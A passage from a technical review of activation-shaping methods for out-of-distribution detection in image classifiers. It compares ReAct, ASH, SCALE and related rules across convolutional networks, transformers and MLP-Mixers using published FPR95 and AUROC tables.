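| ASH-S, p = 90 | ODIN | 50.80 | 28.59 | 87.57 | 93.34 |
| ASH-S, p = 90 | Energy | 57.47 | 22.80 | 87.05 | 95.12 |
| ASH-B, p = 65 | Energy | 57.47 | 22.73 | 87.05 | 95.06 |

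Clipping lowers FPR95 most with energy, by 27.0 points, compared with 12.4 with ODIN and 8.7 with MSP. The AUROC gains are much closer, at 6.8, 5.3 and 5.1 points respectively. MSP would not have improved if clipping had only shifted every logit by the same amount, so clipping must also change the gaps between logits.

The proof behind ReAct can't explain any benefit to MSP, because it relies on adding a constant to all the weights, which has no effect on MSP. The benefit that Sun and colleagues report from adding the constant must therefore apply to other scores.

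A strictly uniform shift is also unlikely in an ordinary network. Dietterich and Guyer argued that standard training makes each unit's weights sum to almost zero across the classes, which keeps the average logit nearly constant. Clipping can still lower the few highest logits together. If the top ten of 1,000 logits fall by 2 each, the other 990 need to rise by only 0.02 to keep the average the same. Energy then falls by almost 2, and MSP barely changes.

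ODIN complicates this account because, after clipping, it is almost 13 points worse than energy. Sun and Li, who report the same ODIN baseline, left the ImageNet images unaltered, so the linear approximation applies. If the average logit is constant, ODIN ranks inputs almost exactly as maximum logit does, and it should benefit fully when the top logits fall. The gap means that either the average logit varies on this network or the logits below the top one account for much of energy's advantage. Comparing maximum logit with and without clipping would help to decide between these explanations.

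Lookalike classes probably limit how much clipping improves MSP's FPR95, because clipping doesn't help the network tell them apart. ID photographs from these classes set the FPR95 threshold but have less influence on AUROC. The CIFAR results fit this explanation. With ten classes, ReAct lowers FPR95 by two to three points for all three scores. With 100 classes, it lowers FPR95 by 12.3 points for energy, 6.3 for ODIN and 5.3 for MSP.

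The ASH results are harder to compare across scores because the variant changes with the score. The last row of the table gives a fair comparison between MSP and energy, since the same ASH-B setting is used with both. It lowers FPR95 by 26.9 points with MSP and 34.7 with energy. The AUROC gains are almost identical, at 8.1 and 8.0 points. ASH-B moves activation towards the strongest units, which should raise some classes' logits much more than others, so it makes sense that MSP benefits.

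Djurisic and colleagues don't use ASH-S with MSP in this comparison. Rounding is one practical obstacle to combining them. In the Gaussian model of activations used to justify SCALE, the scaling factor exp(r) is about 51 for ID inputs and 22 for OOD inputs. A gap of 1 between the top two logits therefore grows to at least 22, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the MSP to exactly 1 for both kinds of input. ODIN avoids this because it divides the logits by 1,000 first.

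MSP gains much less from ASH on small images. On CIFAR-10, ASH-P raises its FPR95 slightly, from 48.69% to 48.86%. On CIFAR-100, ASH-B lowers it by only 4 points, compared with almost 20 for energy, although the two results use different pruning percentiles. Sun and Li found that DICE lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-10 by nearly the same amount with MSP (from 48.73% to 43.67%) as with energy.

Energy isn't always the best score to combine with activation shaping. ODIN does better with ReAct on CIFAR-10 (28.81%, against 32.91% with energy; lower is better) and with ASH on CIFAR-100 (38.54%, against 41.40%).

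### Scores based on distance

Some detectors ignore the logits and measure how far an input's activation vector lies from the training data. The Mahalanobis score uses the distance to the nearest class average, relative to how much the activations normally vary. Sun and colleagues say this score suits ReAct poorly because it uses the activations rather than the model's output.

A stronger reason to expect clipping to hurt a distance-based score is that it shrinks unusually large activations. These can mislead a logit-based score, but in a distance-based score they are some of the best evidence that an input is unfamiliar. Suppose a unit averages 0.8 on the training data with a standard deviation of 0.4, and an OOD input sets it to 4.0. The activation is eight standard deviations above the average, so it adds 64 to the squared distance if the units are independent. Clipping it at 1 reduces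 that to 0.25.

SCALE would have no effect on the score from CTM, a detector analysed in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. CTM uses only the angle between the input's vector and each class average, and SCALE multiplies every activation by exp(r), which changes the vector's length but not its direction.

Nearest-neighbour detectors score an input by its distance to close training examples. Djurisic and colleagues added ASH to one on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18, and applied it just after the last block of layers:

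| Rule | Average FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours alone | 28.49 |
| With ASH-S, p = 80 | 26.90 |
| With ASH-S, p = 90 | 28.18 |
| With ASH-B, p = 40 | 21.53 |
| With ASH-B, p = 65 | 35.12 |
| With ASH-B, p = 90 | 37.54 |

At its best setting, ASH-S improves the nearest-neighbour detector by only 1.6 points on average. The detector usually divides each vector by its length, which probably cancels the scaling and leaves only the pruning. The effect also varies between datasets. At p = 90, FPR95 falls from 18.50% to 13.49% on one set of indoor and outdoor scenes (LSUN) but rises from 24.68% to 30.11% on another (iSUN).

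ASH-B does much better at p = 40 and much worse at the other two settings. With only three settings and such large variation between them, the 21.53% is a poor guide to what a user could expect without OOD data to tune on.

### Using two methods together

ReAct and DICE alter different parts of the final layer, so they are easy to combine. The logit of class k becomes the sum of wᵢₖ · min(hᵢ, c) over the weights that DICE keeps. Clipping can still reduce the spikes that reach a class through these important weights, but it has no effect through the weights that DICE removes.

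Sun and Li tested the combination of ReAct and DICE on ResNet-50. The last column shows the error rate we would expect if the two methods corrected errors independently, as a rough guide to how much they overlap. On Textures, for example, ReAct's error rate is 88% of plain energy's and DICE's is 59% of it, so the combination would leave 88% × 59%, or 52%, of plain energy's 53.72% error rate.

| OOD test set | ReAct, FPR95 (%) | DICE, FPR95 (%) | Both, FPR95 (%) | Both, if independent (%) |
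|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 20.38 | 25.63 | 18.64 | 9.4 |
| SUN | 24.20 | 35.15 | 25.45 | 14.4 |
| Places | 33.85 | 46.49 | 36.86 | 24.2 |
| Textures | 47.30 | 31.72 | 28.07 | 27.9 |
| Average | 31.43 | 34.75 | 27.25 | 19.0 |

DICE and ReAct appear to correct different errors on Textures but mostly the same errors on the other datasets. Adding DICE to ReAct makes detection slightly worse on SUN and Places. On average, the combination improves on ReAct by 4.18 points, although Sun and Li give the figure as 5.78 in their text.

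Combining ReAct and DICE works better on MobileNet-v2. Djurisic and colleagues got an average of 31.64% with the combination, compared with 45.02% for ReAct alone and 41.92% for DICE alone, and it beat both on all four datasets. But they tried nine pairs of settings and reported the best, which they apparently chose using the test results. In that pair, DICE removes 10% of the weights, whereas the figure for DICE alone comes from removing 70%.

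ReAct and ASH-S combine less well. Adding clipping to ASH-S worsens its FPR95 from 22.80% to 24.88% on ImageNet, from 15.05% to 16.35% on CIFAR-10, and marginally, from 41.40% to 41.64%, on CIFAR-100. Djurisic and colleagues present these results as ASH improving ReAct, and the combination does outperform ReAct alone. They used a ceiling of 1.0 throughout, and a higher ceiling might do less harm.

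Both methods penalise an input for having a few very strong activations, so clipping can remove the pattern that r is meant to detect. In the ten-unit example, clipping the OOD input's activation of 4.0 to 1.0 raises r from 1.2 to 1.5 and the multiplier from 3.3 to 4.5, which makes the penalty milder.

The settings on ResNet-50 make the overlap worse. A ceiling of 1.0 clips about 205 units on a typical ID photograph, and ASH-S at p = 90 keeps about as many, so if clipping comes first, nearly all the activations that ASH-S keeps equal 1.0. ASH-B also makes the kept activations equal, and the combination's error rate of 24.88% falls between 27.58% for ASH-B and 22.80% for ASH-S at the same percentile. If ASH-S came first, it would multiply the kept activations by at least 2.7, and the ceiling would then remove most or all of the differences between multipliers.

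### When does a change improve the ranking?

*Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* gives a more exact condition. Write the changed score as

s(x) + η · d(x) + smaller terms

Here s is the original score, η is the size of the change, and d(x) is how strongly input x responds. For a small η, AUROC changes at the rate

p₀ · E[d(ID input) − d(OOD input), given that their original scores are equal]

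where p₀ is the density of ID-OOD pairs with equal scores. A slight change can reverse only pairs that are almost tied. It improves AUROC if it raises the ID score more than the OOD score in those pairs, on average, whatever it does to the rest.

The result requires that the smaller terms shrink faster than η uniformly across inputs, that the responses have a finite average size, and that the score differences have a smooth, nonzero density around zero. Large changes don't meet these conditions, but counting corrected and spoiled pairs still works for them. Adding clipping to ASH-S on ImageNet lowers AUROC from 95.12% to 94.27%, so, ignoring ties, clipping spoils more pairs than it corrects, by 0.85% of all pairs.

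The paper doesn't apply the condition to shaping, but SCALE fits it. When the top logit L is positive and the biases are small, SCALE ranks inputs by approximately log L + r. The score log L + ηr gives the maximum-logit ranking at η = 0 and the SCALE ranking at η = 1. A small amount of scaling therefore helps if ID inputs have a higher average r than OOD inputs with the same top logit. The proof behind SCALE instead compares r over all ID and OOD inputs, regardless of their top logit, which could give a different result.

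Likewise, combining two methods helps only if the second separates ID and OOD inputs to which the first gives nearly equal scores. Two methods that each do well alone can add little to each other if the second mostly widens gaps that are already large.

### Evidence from moving features

The paper's experiments change the features differently, by scaling each activation vector to length one and then moving it towards stored vectors from the training images. The score is the highest similarity to any class that the vector reaches along the way, so the movement can never lower an input's score.

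Detection can still get worse. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, when similarity was a Gaussian function of distance, every number of steps tested lowered AUROC. Even the best number, chosen after seeing the results, lowered it by 1.63 points on near-OOD images and 3.07 on far-OOD images. With a different function of distance, three steps raised far-OOD AUROC from 73.76% to 75.58% but lowered near-OOD AUROC from 63.46% to 61.94%.

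One possible cause is that all the classes pull at once and may drag a vector away from the class it resembles most. The paper therefore tests a version in which only the closest class pulls. It chose five steps on one part of the ImageNet validation data and kept that setting for the other datasets:

| Validation data | AUROC before moving (%) | AUROC after moving (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out part | 71.79 | 72.93 |
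| CIFAR-10 | 89.42 | 87.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.26 | 83.84 |
| ImageNet-200 | 88.09 | 87.53 |

AUROC fell in all nine runs on the last three datasets. In one CIFAR-10 run, moving the features corrected 0.57% of pairs and spoiled 2.17%. None of the 20,205 paths on these datasets switched to a different closest class, so switching can't explain the decline. These results are good evidence that making features look more typical doesn't guarantee better detection, though they cover only one family of rules.

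A separate experiment tests the condition about tied pairs by moving each vector slightly *away* from its closest class average, and further if its MSP is low. This lowers both ID and OOD scores. The two right-hand columns show how much more the OOD score falls, in arbitrary units.

| ID data and network | AUROC change (points) | Extra OOD drop, all pairs | Extra OOD drop, closest 5% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
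| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | +0.056 | 182.9 | 13.3 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | +0.219 | 199.7 | 34.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −0.006 | 66.0 | −0.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | −0.016 | 180.2 | −0.6 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | −0.027 | 219.9 | −1.9 |

The closest pairs correctly predict whether the change raises or lowers AUROC in all five rows and in 14 of the 15 individual runs. Using all pairs instead predicts that the change helps everywhere, and most on ImageNet-200, where AUROC fell.

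The AUROC changes are tiny, however, and the runs within each row share validation images. The paper also measures the close pairs and the AUROC change on the same images, so the agreement is more a check of the mathematics than a prediction about new data. Using the condition to choose a shaping method would also require stand-in OOD images whose near-ties resemble those of the real OOD images.

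## Why do these methods fail on some architectures?

Most results so far come from convolutional networks that end with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. In these networks, an activation of zero means that a unit hasn't responded, and many units are at or near zero for any given image. ASH and SCALE rely on this when they treat the sum of the activations as the total response and the largest activations as the most important, which makes sense only if no activation is negative.

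Many newer networks don't meet that condition. Guglielmo and Masana looked at ten of the most accurate ImageNet models on a public leaderboard. Only two, a RegNet and a ResNet-152, guarantee nonnegative penultimate activations. The other eight, which include transformers and convolutional networks, use smooth alternatives to ReLU and have no final step that removes negative values.

### What happens to the scaling factor

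When no activation is negative, r is at least 1, but negative activations can make it much smaller. For example, the activations (2, 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −1.8) sum to 0.2 and the two largest sum to 3, so r is 0.07. The multiplier exp(r) is then 1.07, so SCALE barely changes the score. If the last activation were −2.2 instead, the sum would be −0.2 and the multiplier 0.94, which would lower a positive score.

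A vector with a large spike, (6, 0.1, −1, −1.4, −1.6, −1.9), also sums to 0.2. Its multiplier is 1.03, almost the same as for the first vector. In the ten-unit example with nonnegative activations, the multipliers were 16.9 and 3.3. So r now mostly reflects how nearly the positive and negative values cancel, and no longer measures how concentrated the activation is.

The percentile p also stops working as intended. Guglielmo and Masana point out that the theory behind SCALE requires r to rise steadily as p rises. In the first vector, r instead falls and then rises. It is 1 when all six units count, 0.10 for the top five, 0.06 for the top three and 0.10 for the top one. Raising p first excludes negative values, which increases the denominator of r, and only later excludes positive ones, which reduces it.

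Adding 3 to every activation and adjusting the biases to compensate leaves all the logits, and therefore the classifier, unchanged, but r for the first vector rises from 0.07 to 2.02. Without a ReLU to give zero a fixed meaning, zero is an arbitrary point on the scale, and any rule that sums activations or sets them to zero depends on that arbitrary choice. ReAct doesn't, because its ceiling is a percentile of the ID activations and would also rise by 3. So would the profile that RAS substitutes for an input's own values.

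### Transformers and MLPs

Zhao and colleagues tested the main rules, with the settings from the original papers, on convolutional networks, two families of transformers (ViT and Swin) and MLP-Mixers. These transformers and MLP-Mixers both divide an image into patches and exchange information between them, but MLP-Mixers do this with ordinary fully connected layers. The table gives the average AUROC over eight OOD sets, with ImageNet as the ID data. All the shaping rules use the energy score.

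| Rule | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ViT-L | Swin-S | Swin-B | Mixer-B | Mixer-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no shaping | 76.26 | 77.40 | 78.40 | 80.89 | 77.26 | 80.31 | 79.93 |
| Energy, no shaping | 81.01 | 67.65 | 70.11 | 75.95 | 60.14 | 78.42 | 79.01 |
| ReAct | 86.54 | 76.86 | 81.07 | 85.10 | 80.10 | 77.18 | 78.32 |
| BFAct | 86.01 | 80.16 | 81.12 | 85.57 | 84.36 | 67.87 | 70.59 |
| DICE | 83.64 | 71.32 | 67.08 | 49.06 | 50.10 | 80.60 | 80.75 |
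| ASH-P | 83.00 | 21.17 | 20.27 | 21.78 | 22.11 | 35.85 | 29.69 |
| ASH-B | 88.62 | 46.68 | 38.95 | 36.54 | 49.85 | 21.73 | 83.15 |
| ASH-S | 90.25 | 18.52 | 18.61 | 18.26 | 19.27 | 33.91 | 19.29 |
| VRA | 88.58 | 35.66 | 16.70 | 20.34 | 17.64 | 18.73 | 21.23 |
| OptFS | 88.56 | 82.66 | 82.94 | 84.99 | 84.21 | 75.94 | 78.11 |

DICE performs at chance on both Swin models, and ASH-B performs roughly at chance on ViT-B and Swin-B. ASH-S, the best rule on ResNet-50, is far below chance on all six other networks. An AUROC of 18.52% means it usually gives an OOD input a higher score than an in-distribution input. Reversing the sign of the score would give 81.48%, close to the best result in that column, so the shaped activations still contain plenty of information about whether an input is OOD.

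The gains from the rules that do work depend on the baseline. Averaged over the six networks without convolutions, energy reaches 71.9%, MSP 79.0%, ReAct 79.8% and OptFS 81.5%. OptFS improves on energy by almost ten points but on MSP by only 2.5, and it is worse than MSP on both Mixers. DICE has the lowest FPR95 values in the comparison on the Mixers, at 57.12% and 61.98%.

### Two separate failures

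Settings chosen for convolutional networks could explain some of these results. Guglielmo and Masana mostly avoided this problem by tuning each rule on held-out OOD data. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers, and EfficientNet-B0 is a small convolutional network with a smooth alternative to ReLU. The table gives the average AUROC over five OpenOOD test sets.

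| Rule | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Base | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, no shaping | 76.76 | 69.36 | 59.36 | 72.35 |
| ReAct | 84.27 | 77.87 | 80.85 | 79.12 |
| DICE | 43.32 | 57.78 | 58.10 | 75.53 |
| ASH-P | 63.24 | 31.68 | 16.89 | 22.32 |
| ASH-B | 47.50 | 31.01 | 65.33 | 52.57 |
| ASH-S | 56.18 | 32.59 | 26.86 | 22.68 |
| SCALE | 59.05 | 60.10 | 65.22 | 68.64 |
| AdaSCALE-A | 84.62 | 84.32 | 85.79 | 82.43 |
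| RAS | 83.78 | 83.31 | 84.86 | 81.48 |

The ASH figures for ConvNeXt-Tiny are doubtful. In their detailed results for that network, Guglielmo and Masana give ASH an average of 70.86%, which doesn't match the figure for any of its three variants here.

On ConvNeXt and ViT, SCALE scores within about ten points of plain energy, sometimes higher and sometimes lower, and ASH-S scores within ten points of ASH-P. We would expect this if r is close to zero for most inputs, because the multiplier is then close to 1. That makes SCALE nearly the same as plain energy and ASH-S nearly the same as ASH-P.

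The failure of r can't explain why ASH does so much worse than SCALE. ASH-P doesn't use r, and its AUROC on ViT-B/16 is still 22.32%, although Guglielmo and Masana list it as applicable to transformers. Pruning must therefore cause most of the drop in performance.

ASH prunes the activations with the lowest values rather than the smallest magnitudes, so it removes a strongly negative activation before a weakly positive one. Djurisic and colleagues chose this rule on the grounds that penultimate activations are never negative. But a negative activation with a negative weight raises the logit. If the six activations above have weights (0.5, 0.2, 0, −0.1, −0.5, −0.6), the logit is 2.83, and the three negative activations contribute 1.63 of it. Keeping only the two largest values reduces the logit to 1.20, whereas keeping the two largest magnitudes, 2 and −1.8, reduces it to 2.08.

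VRA similarly sets every activation below a threshold to zero, so a positive threshold removes all negative activations. These rules therefore lose information, but that loss doesn't fully explain why the order of ID and OOD inputs reverses. The surviving positive values may mostly measure how extreme the activations are, and the Anti-coh paper reports that OOD inputs to such networks tend to have more extreme activations on both sides of zero.

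EfficientNet-B0 fits this account less well. SCALE is almost 18 points worse than energy there, so r must be misleading and not just uninformative.

### Is LayerNorm to blame?

*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) offers a different explanation, that ASH assumes sparse activations, whereas LayerNorm makes a transformer's features "uniformly distributed". In its experiments, ASH had an AUROC of 36.8% on ViT-B/16, compared with 79.3% for plain energy and 83.7% for ASH on ResNet-50. The paper describes the ViT result as "near-chance", although it is well below chance.

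LayerNorm is a normalisation step that transformers often apply just before the final linear layer. It computes

hᵢ = γᵢ · (xᵢ − m)/s + βᵢ

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that one input's values, and γᵢ and βᵢ are learned. Batch normalisation, by contrast, uses statistics stored from training.

Before the learned γ and β are applied, the normalised values for every input have a variance of 1 and a mean of 0, so they sum to zero and some are negative. If every γ were equal and every β were 0, r would be zero for every input, and SCALE would do nothing. All the vectors would also have the same length, so the final layer would receive no information about the strength of the overall response. This may partly explain why energy does badly on some transformers.

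LayerNorm doesn't determine the shape of the distribution. Suppose one of ViT-B's 768 units is at 1 and the rest are at 0. After normalisation, the first is at 27.7 and the others are at −0.04, which is about as spiky as a vector can be. A vector with half its values at 1 and half at −1 passes through unchanged. Yang and colleagues' plots show ViT activations that are roughly symmetric around zero, but that symmetry is a property of the trained network, not a consequence of LayerNorm.

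LayerNorm can't be a sufficient cause either. Zhao and colleagues also tested ViT-B/16 after fine-tuning it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100:

| Rule | AUROC, ImageNet (%) | AUROC, CIFAR-10 (%) | AUROC, CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, no shaping | 67.65 | 97.22 | 88.82 |
| ReAct | 76.86 | 97.29 | 88.84 |
| ASH-P | 21.17 | 95.31 | 87.66 |
| ASH-B | 46.68 | 69.54 | 56.39 |
| ASH-S | 18.52 | 91.06 | 84.25 |
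| VRA | 35.66 | 96.86 | 88.49 |

All three columns use the same architecture, including LayerNorm, but ASH-P worsens detection by only one or two points on the CIFAR tasks, instead of 46. Perhaps the positive activations alone are enough to identify one of ten or a hundred classes. ASH-B's results also vary within one architecture. Its AUROC is 21.73% on one Mixer and 83.15% on the other, which is a different size.

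The methods can also fail without LayerNorm. EfficientNet uses batch normalisation, and all three versions of ASH do worse on it than plain energy. LayerNorm explains at most why negative activations are present and why r tends towards zero. How much this harms detection depends on what the network has learned to do with those negative activations.

Comparing results from different studies is also risky because the same architecture can have different trained weights. Yang and colleagues report an AUROC of 84.0% for plain energy on Swin-B, while Zhao and colleagues report 60.14%. Six of their eight OOD sets are the same, so differences in training probably account for much of the gap. On the Swin-B that Yang and colleagues used, SCALE raised AUROC to 85.0% but left FPR95 unchanged at 44.8%, while ASH lowered AUROC to 53.4%.

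### Convolutional networks differ too

A ReLU at the end doesn't guarantee that a rule will transfer. Xu and colleagues, the group behind VRA, tested ResNetv2-101, a deeper network with a revised layer order, on the original ImageNet test:

| OOD test set | FPR95, energy (%) | FPR95, ReAct (%) | FPR95, VRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 64.91 | 49.97 | 27.26 |
| SUN | 65.33 | 65.30 | 34.53 |
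| Places | 73.02 | 73.12 | 47.31 |
| Textures | 80.87 | 80.82 | 30.69 |
| Average | 71.03 | 67.30 | 34.95 |

Clipping helps only on iNaturalist, whereas VRA, which also zeroes low activations and sets separate limits for each unit, roughly halves the average error rate. But clipping can help more on BiT, another ResNetv2 model, where Xu and colleagues found that ReAct lowered FPR95 on Textures from 73.91% to 50.25%.

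They also tried ten convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. ReAct lowered the average FPR95 by 22 to 27 points on all five ordinary ResNets (18 to 152 layers) but made almost no difference on MobileNetV3. On VGG-16, an older design, ReAct raised FPR95 from 54.33% to 67.81%, while VRA lowered it to 32.99%.

VGG-16 exists both with and without batch normalisation, so it can be used to test whether mismatched batch statistics cause the spikes that ReAct removes. Clipping made detection worse in both versions. In the one with batch normalisation, it raised FPR95 from 50.49% to 59.02%, which shows that batch normalisation isn't enough for clipping to help. Xu and colleagues conclude that batch normalisation may not be the only reason for overconfidence on OOD data.

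The best version of ASH changes as well. These are the average FPR95 results from Djurisic and colleagues on the same four OOD sets:

| Rule | ResNet-50 (%) | DenseNet-121 (%) | VGG-16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, no shaping | 58.41 | 50.40 | 54.33 |
| ASH-B, p = 65 | 22.73 | 47.08 | 32.20 |
| ASH-B, p = 90 | 27.58 | 30.38 | not given |
| ASH-S, p = 90 | 22.80 | 30.30 | 52.09 |
| ASH-S, p = 99 | 40.49 | not given | 41.49 |

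ASH-B at p = 65 is the best choice on ResNet-50 and VGG-16 but hardly helps on DenseNet-121. ASH-S at p = 90 works well on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 but barely helps on VGG-16.

Sparsity could explain both odd results on VGG-16. Its penultimate layer is fully connected, so its activations go straight from the ReLU to the final layer. In a ResNet, each penultimate activation is an average over many positions in the image, which is rarely exactly zero. Suppose that only 8% of VGG-16's units are active for a typical image. The 90th percentile is then zero, ASH-S keeps every active unit, and r is 1 for every input. ReAct's usual ceiling, the 90th percentile over ID data, would also be at or near zero, so clipping there would erase most of the signal. Neither group reports how sparse the layer is, so this is a guess, but it would be easy to check.

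### Why the layer matters

Clipping activations in the earlier blocks of ResNet-50 worked worse than not clipping at all, and ASH is just as sensitive to where it is applied. Djurisic and colleagues applied ASH at five places in the same network. They put it just before the last ReLU when they applied it in a block.

| Position | Rule | FPR95 (%) | ID accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | ASH-P, p = 90 | 93.55 | 28.57 |
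| Second block | ASH-P, p = 90 | 70.45 | 62.78 |
| Third block | ASH-P, p = 90 | 63.38 | 75.36 |
| Third block | ASH-S, p = 90 | 98.51 | 5.21 |
| Third block | ASH-S, p = 70 | 97.72 | 19.32 |
| Fourth block | ASH-S, p = 90 | 34.69 | 75.83 |
| Penultimate layer | ASH-S, p = 90 | 22.80 | 74.98 |
| Nowhere | Energy only | 58.41 | 76.13 |

At the third block, ASH-P and ASH-S keep the same activations, but ASH-S also multiplies them. ASH-P barely lowers accuracy, so the multiplier alone must cause the drop to 5.21% with ASH-S.

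Multiplying all activations by the same factor just before the final linear layer keeps the logits in the same order, apart from the effect of the biases. In the middle of the network, the activations still have to pass through convolutions and batch normalisation, which subtracts a stored mean that doesn't scale with the input. Suppose two channels have values 2 and 1, each with a stored mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. After normalisation and a ReLU, they become 1 and 0. If ASH-S first multiplies both by 10, they become 37 and 17, so the second channel is strongly active when it should be off. If it multiplies both by 0.1, they both become 0. The same distortion happens again in each later block.

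After the fourth block, only a ReLU, an averaging step and the final layer remain. Multiplying the input to any of these by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, again apart from the biases. Accuracy here is 75.83%.

Placing ASH before a ReLU also lets negative values into the sum that defines r. The multiplier at the third block could therefore be very small or very large, and the published figures don't show which.

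Rules that keep activations within their normal range should be safer in early layers. Guglielmo and Masana tried RAS at each layer of the ResNet-18 networks, and another layer clearly beat the penultimate one only on CIFAR-10. When they applied RAS to all blocks at once, AUROC rose from 82.09% to 83.50% on CIFAR-100 but fell from 83.31% to 80.38% on ImageNet with ConvNeXt-Tiny.

### What still helps on transformers

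ReAct, AdaSCALE, RAS and OptFS all outperform plain energy on the ImageNet ViTs. RAS had the lowest FPR95 of the rules that Guglielmo and Masana tested on ViT-B/16, at 55.19%. AdaSCALE-A had an FPR95 of 56.73%, ReAct 66.15% and energy 88.48%.

On that network, however, some detectors do better without any shaping:

| Detector on ViT-B/16 | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy with RAS | 81.48 | 55.19 |
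| MSP | 81.03 | 63.75 |
| GEN | 85.33 | 47.65 |
| Mahalanobis | 87.18 | 44.43 |
| RMDS | 87.60 | 43.40 |

GEN uses only the softmax probabilities and measures how close the largest ones are to 0 or 1. RMDS, a version of the Mahalanobis score, compares an input's distance to the nearest class average with its distance to the training data as a whole. The order was different on ResNet-50, where SCALE reached 90.42% AUROC, GEN 84.60% and RMDS 82.63%. For a ViT like this one, changing the score is a better first step than reshaping the activations.

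Clipping did better in tests by Yang and colleagues. On their ViT-B/16, ReAct had the lowest FPR95 of 17 detectors, at 57.7%, and raised AUROC from 79.3% to 81.8%. Their own method, CORE, reached an AUROC of 84.3%. It splits the activation vector into a part that points along the predicted class's weights and a remainder, which doesn't affect that class's logit. It then adds to the energy score a measure of how closely the remainder's direction matches the average for that class. Scoring inputs by the remainder alone gave an AUROC of 82.3% on ViT-B/16 and 88.2% on Swin-B, so the remainder in these transformers contains a lot of useful information that reshaping the predicted class's logit isn't designed to use.

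Shaping can also help a distance-based score. On a Swin transformer, Guglielmo and Masana lowered the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score from 52.4% to 37.6% by applying RAS first. Rescaling every vector to a standard length instead gave 38.9%, so most of the benefit came from equalising the lengths.

Vision-language models such as CLIP pose a further problem for scaling. CLIP labels an image by comparing its vector with vectors for written class names, and it divides each vector by its length before the comparison. Multiplying the activations by a positive factor, as SCALE does, therefore has no effect. Multiplying the logits instead would avoid this problem, but r would still be the wrong factor because CLIP's image vectors contain negative values.

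## How much of the gain survives harder tests and fair tuning?

The original ImageNet test uses plants, scenes and textures that look little like most ImageNet classes, so it mainly measures how well a detector handles obvious OOD inputs. The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, by Zhang and colleagues, adds two near-OOD sets, whose images are less obviously different from the ImageNet classes. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1k. NINCO, the hand-checked set from Bitterwolf and colleagues, has 5,879 images. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a broad collection of photographs.

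Xu and colleagues, who introduced SCALE, compared the main methods on these sets with a ResNet-50. TempScale in the table is MSP computed after dividing every logit by the same constant, without activation shaping.

| Detector | Near-OOD FPR95 (%) | Near-OOD AUROC (%) | Far-OOD FPR95 (%) | Far-OOD AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 65.67 | 76.02 | 51.47 | 85.23 |
| TempScale | 64.51 | 77.14 | 46.67 | 87.56 |
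| Energy | 68.56 | 75.89 | 38.40 | 89.47 |
| ReAct | 66.75 | 77.38 | 26.31 | 93.67 |
| ASH-S | 62.03 | 79.63 | 16.86 | 96.47 |
| SCALE | 59.76 | 81.36 | 16.53 | 96.53 |

SCALE cuts the plain energy score's FPR95 by 57% on far-OOD images but by only 13% on near-OOD images. ReAct cuts it by 31% on far-OOD and less than 3% on near-OOD. The difference is smaller in AUROC, where SCALE gains 7.1 points on far-OOD and 5.5 on near-OOD.

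Energy is also a weak baseline for near-OOD images, where MSP and TempScale both have a lower FPR95 than either energy or ReAct. SCALE's near-OOD lead shrinks to less than five points when measured against TempScale instead of energy. On NINCO, the distance-based RMDS score has an FPR95 of 52.20% without shaping, about the same as SCALE (51.80%) and slightly better than ASH-S (53.26%). On SSB-hard, clipping worsens FPR95 from 76.54% to 77.57%.

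On far-OOD images, ASH-S and SCALE score almost the same. Xu and colleagues write that SCALE leads by 0.26 points of AUROC, but its lead in their table is 0.06 points.

ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so diverse that it is hard to decide by content which images are "near", so Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet sets by how well detectors did on them. ImageNet's near-OOD sets are therefore hard partly by definition. For CIFAR, they grouped the sets by content.

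### A different FPR95

OpenOOD also seems to compute FPR95 with the classes reversed. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of *ID* images that a detector rejects when its threshold is set to reject 95% of *OOD* images. The example in the first section had twenty ID scores from 1 to 20 and OOD scores of 0.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5, and its usual FPR95 was 50%. Rejecting all four OOD inputs requires a threshold above 5.5, which also rejects five of the twenty ID inputs, so the reversed FPR95 is 25%. AUROC is the same whichever class is positive.

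The FPR95 figures in the table above almost certainly follow the reversed definition. For energy on iNaturalist, Xu and colleagues list an AUROC of 90.63%, close to the 89.95% of the original test, but an FPR95 of 31.33% instead of 55.72%. Their five per-dataset figures for energy average exactly 50.46%, the figure Guglielmo and Masana report for ImageNet, so Guglielmo and Masana's FPR95 results probably follow the reversed definition too. Neither set of results should be compared with the FPR95 figures from the original ImageNet test.

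The near-OOD column implies that SCALE would have to reject about 60% of ordinary ImageNet photographs to catch 95% of the near-OOD images.

### The CIFAR results don't carry over

On small images the gain often disappears. The original tests used a DenseNet-101 and six OOD sets, while OpenOOD uses a ResNet-18, two near-OOD sets and four far-OOD sets. The table shows average AUROC. The rows for the original tests show ASH-S, while OpenOOD gives a single figure for ASH.

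| ID data | Test | Energy (%) | ReAct (%) | ASH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 94.57 | 94.95 | 96.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | OpenOOD, near | 87.58 | 87.11 | 75.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | OpenOOD, far | 91.21 | 90.42 | 78.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 81.19 | 84.47 | 90.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | OpenOOD, near | 80.91 | 80.77 | 78.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | OpenOOD, far | 79.77 | 80.39 | 80.58 |

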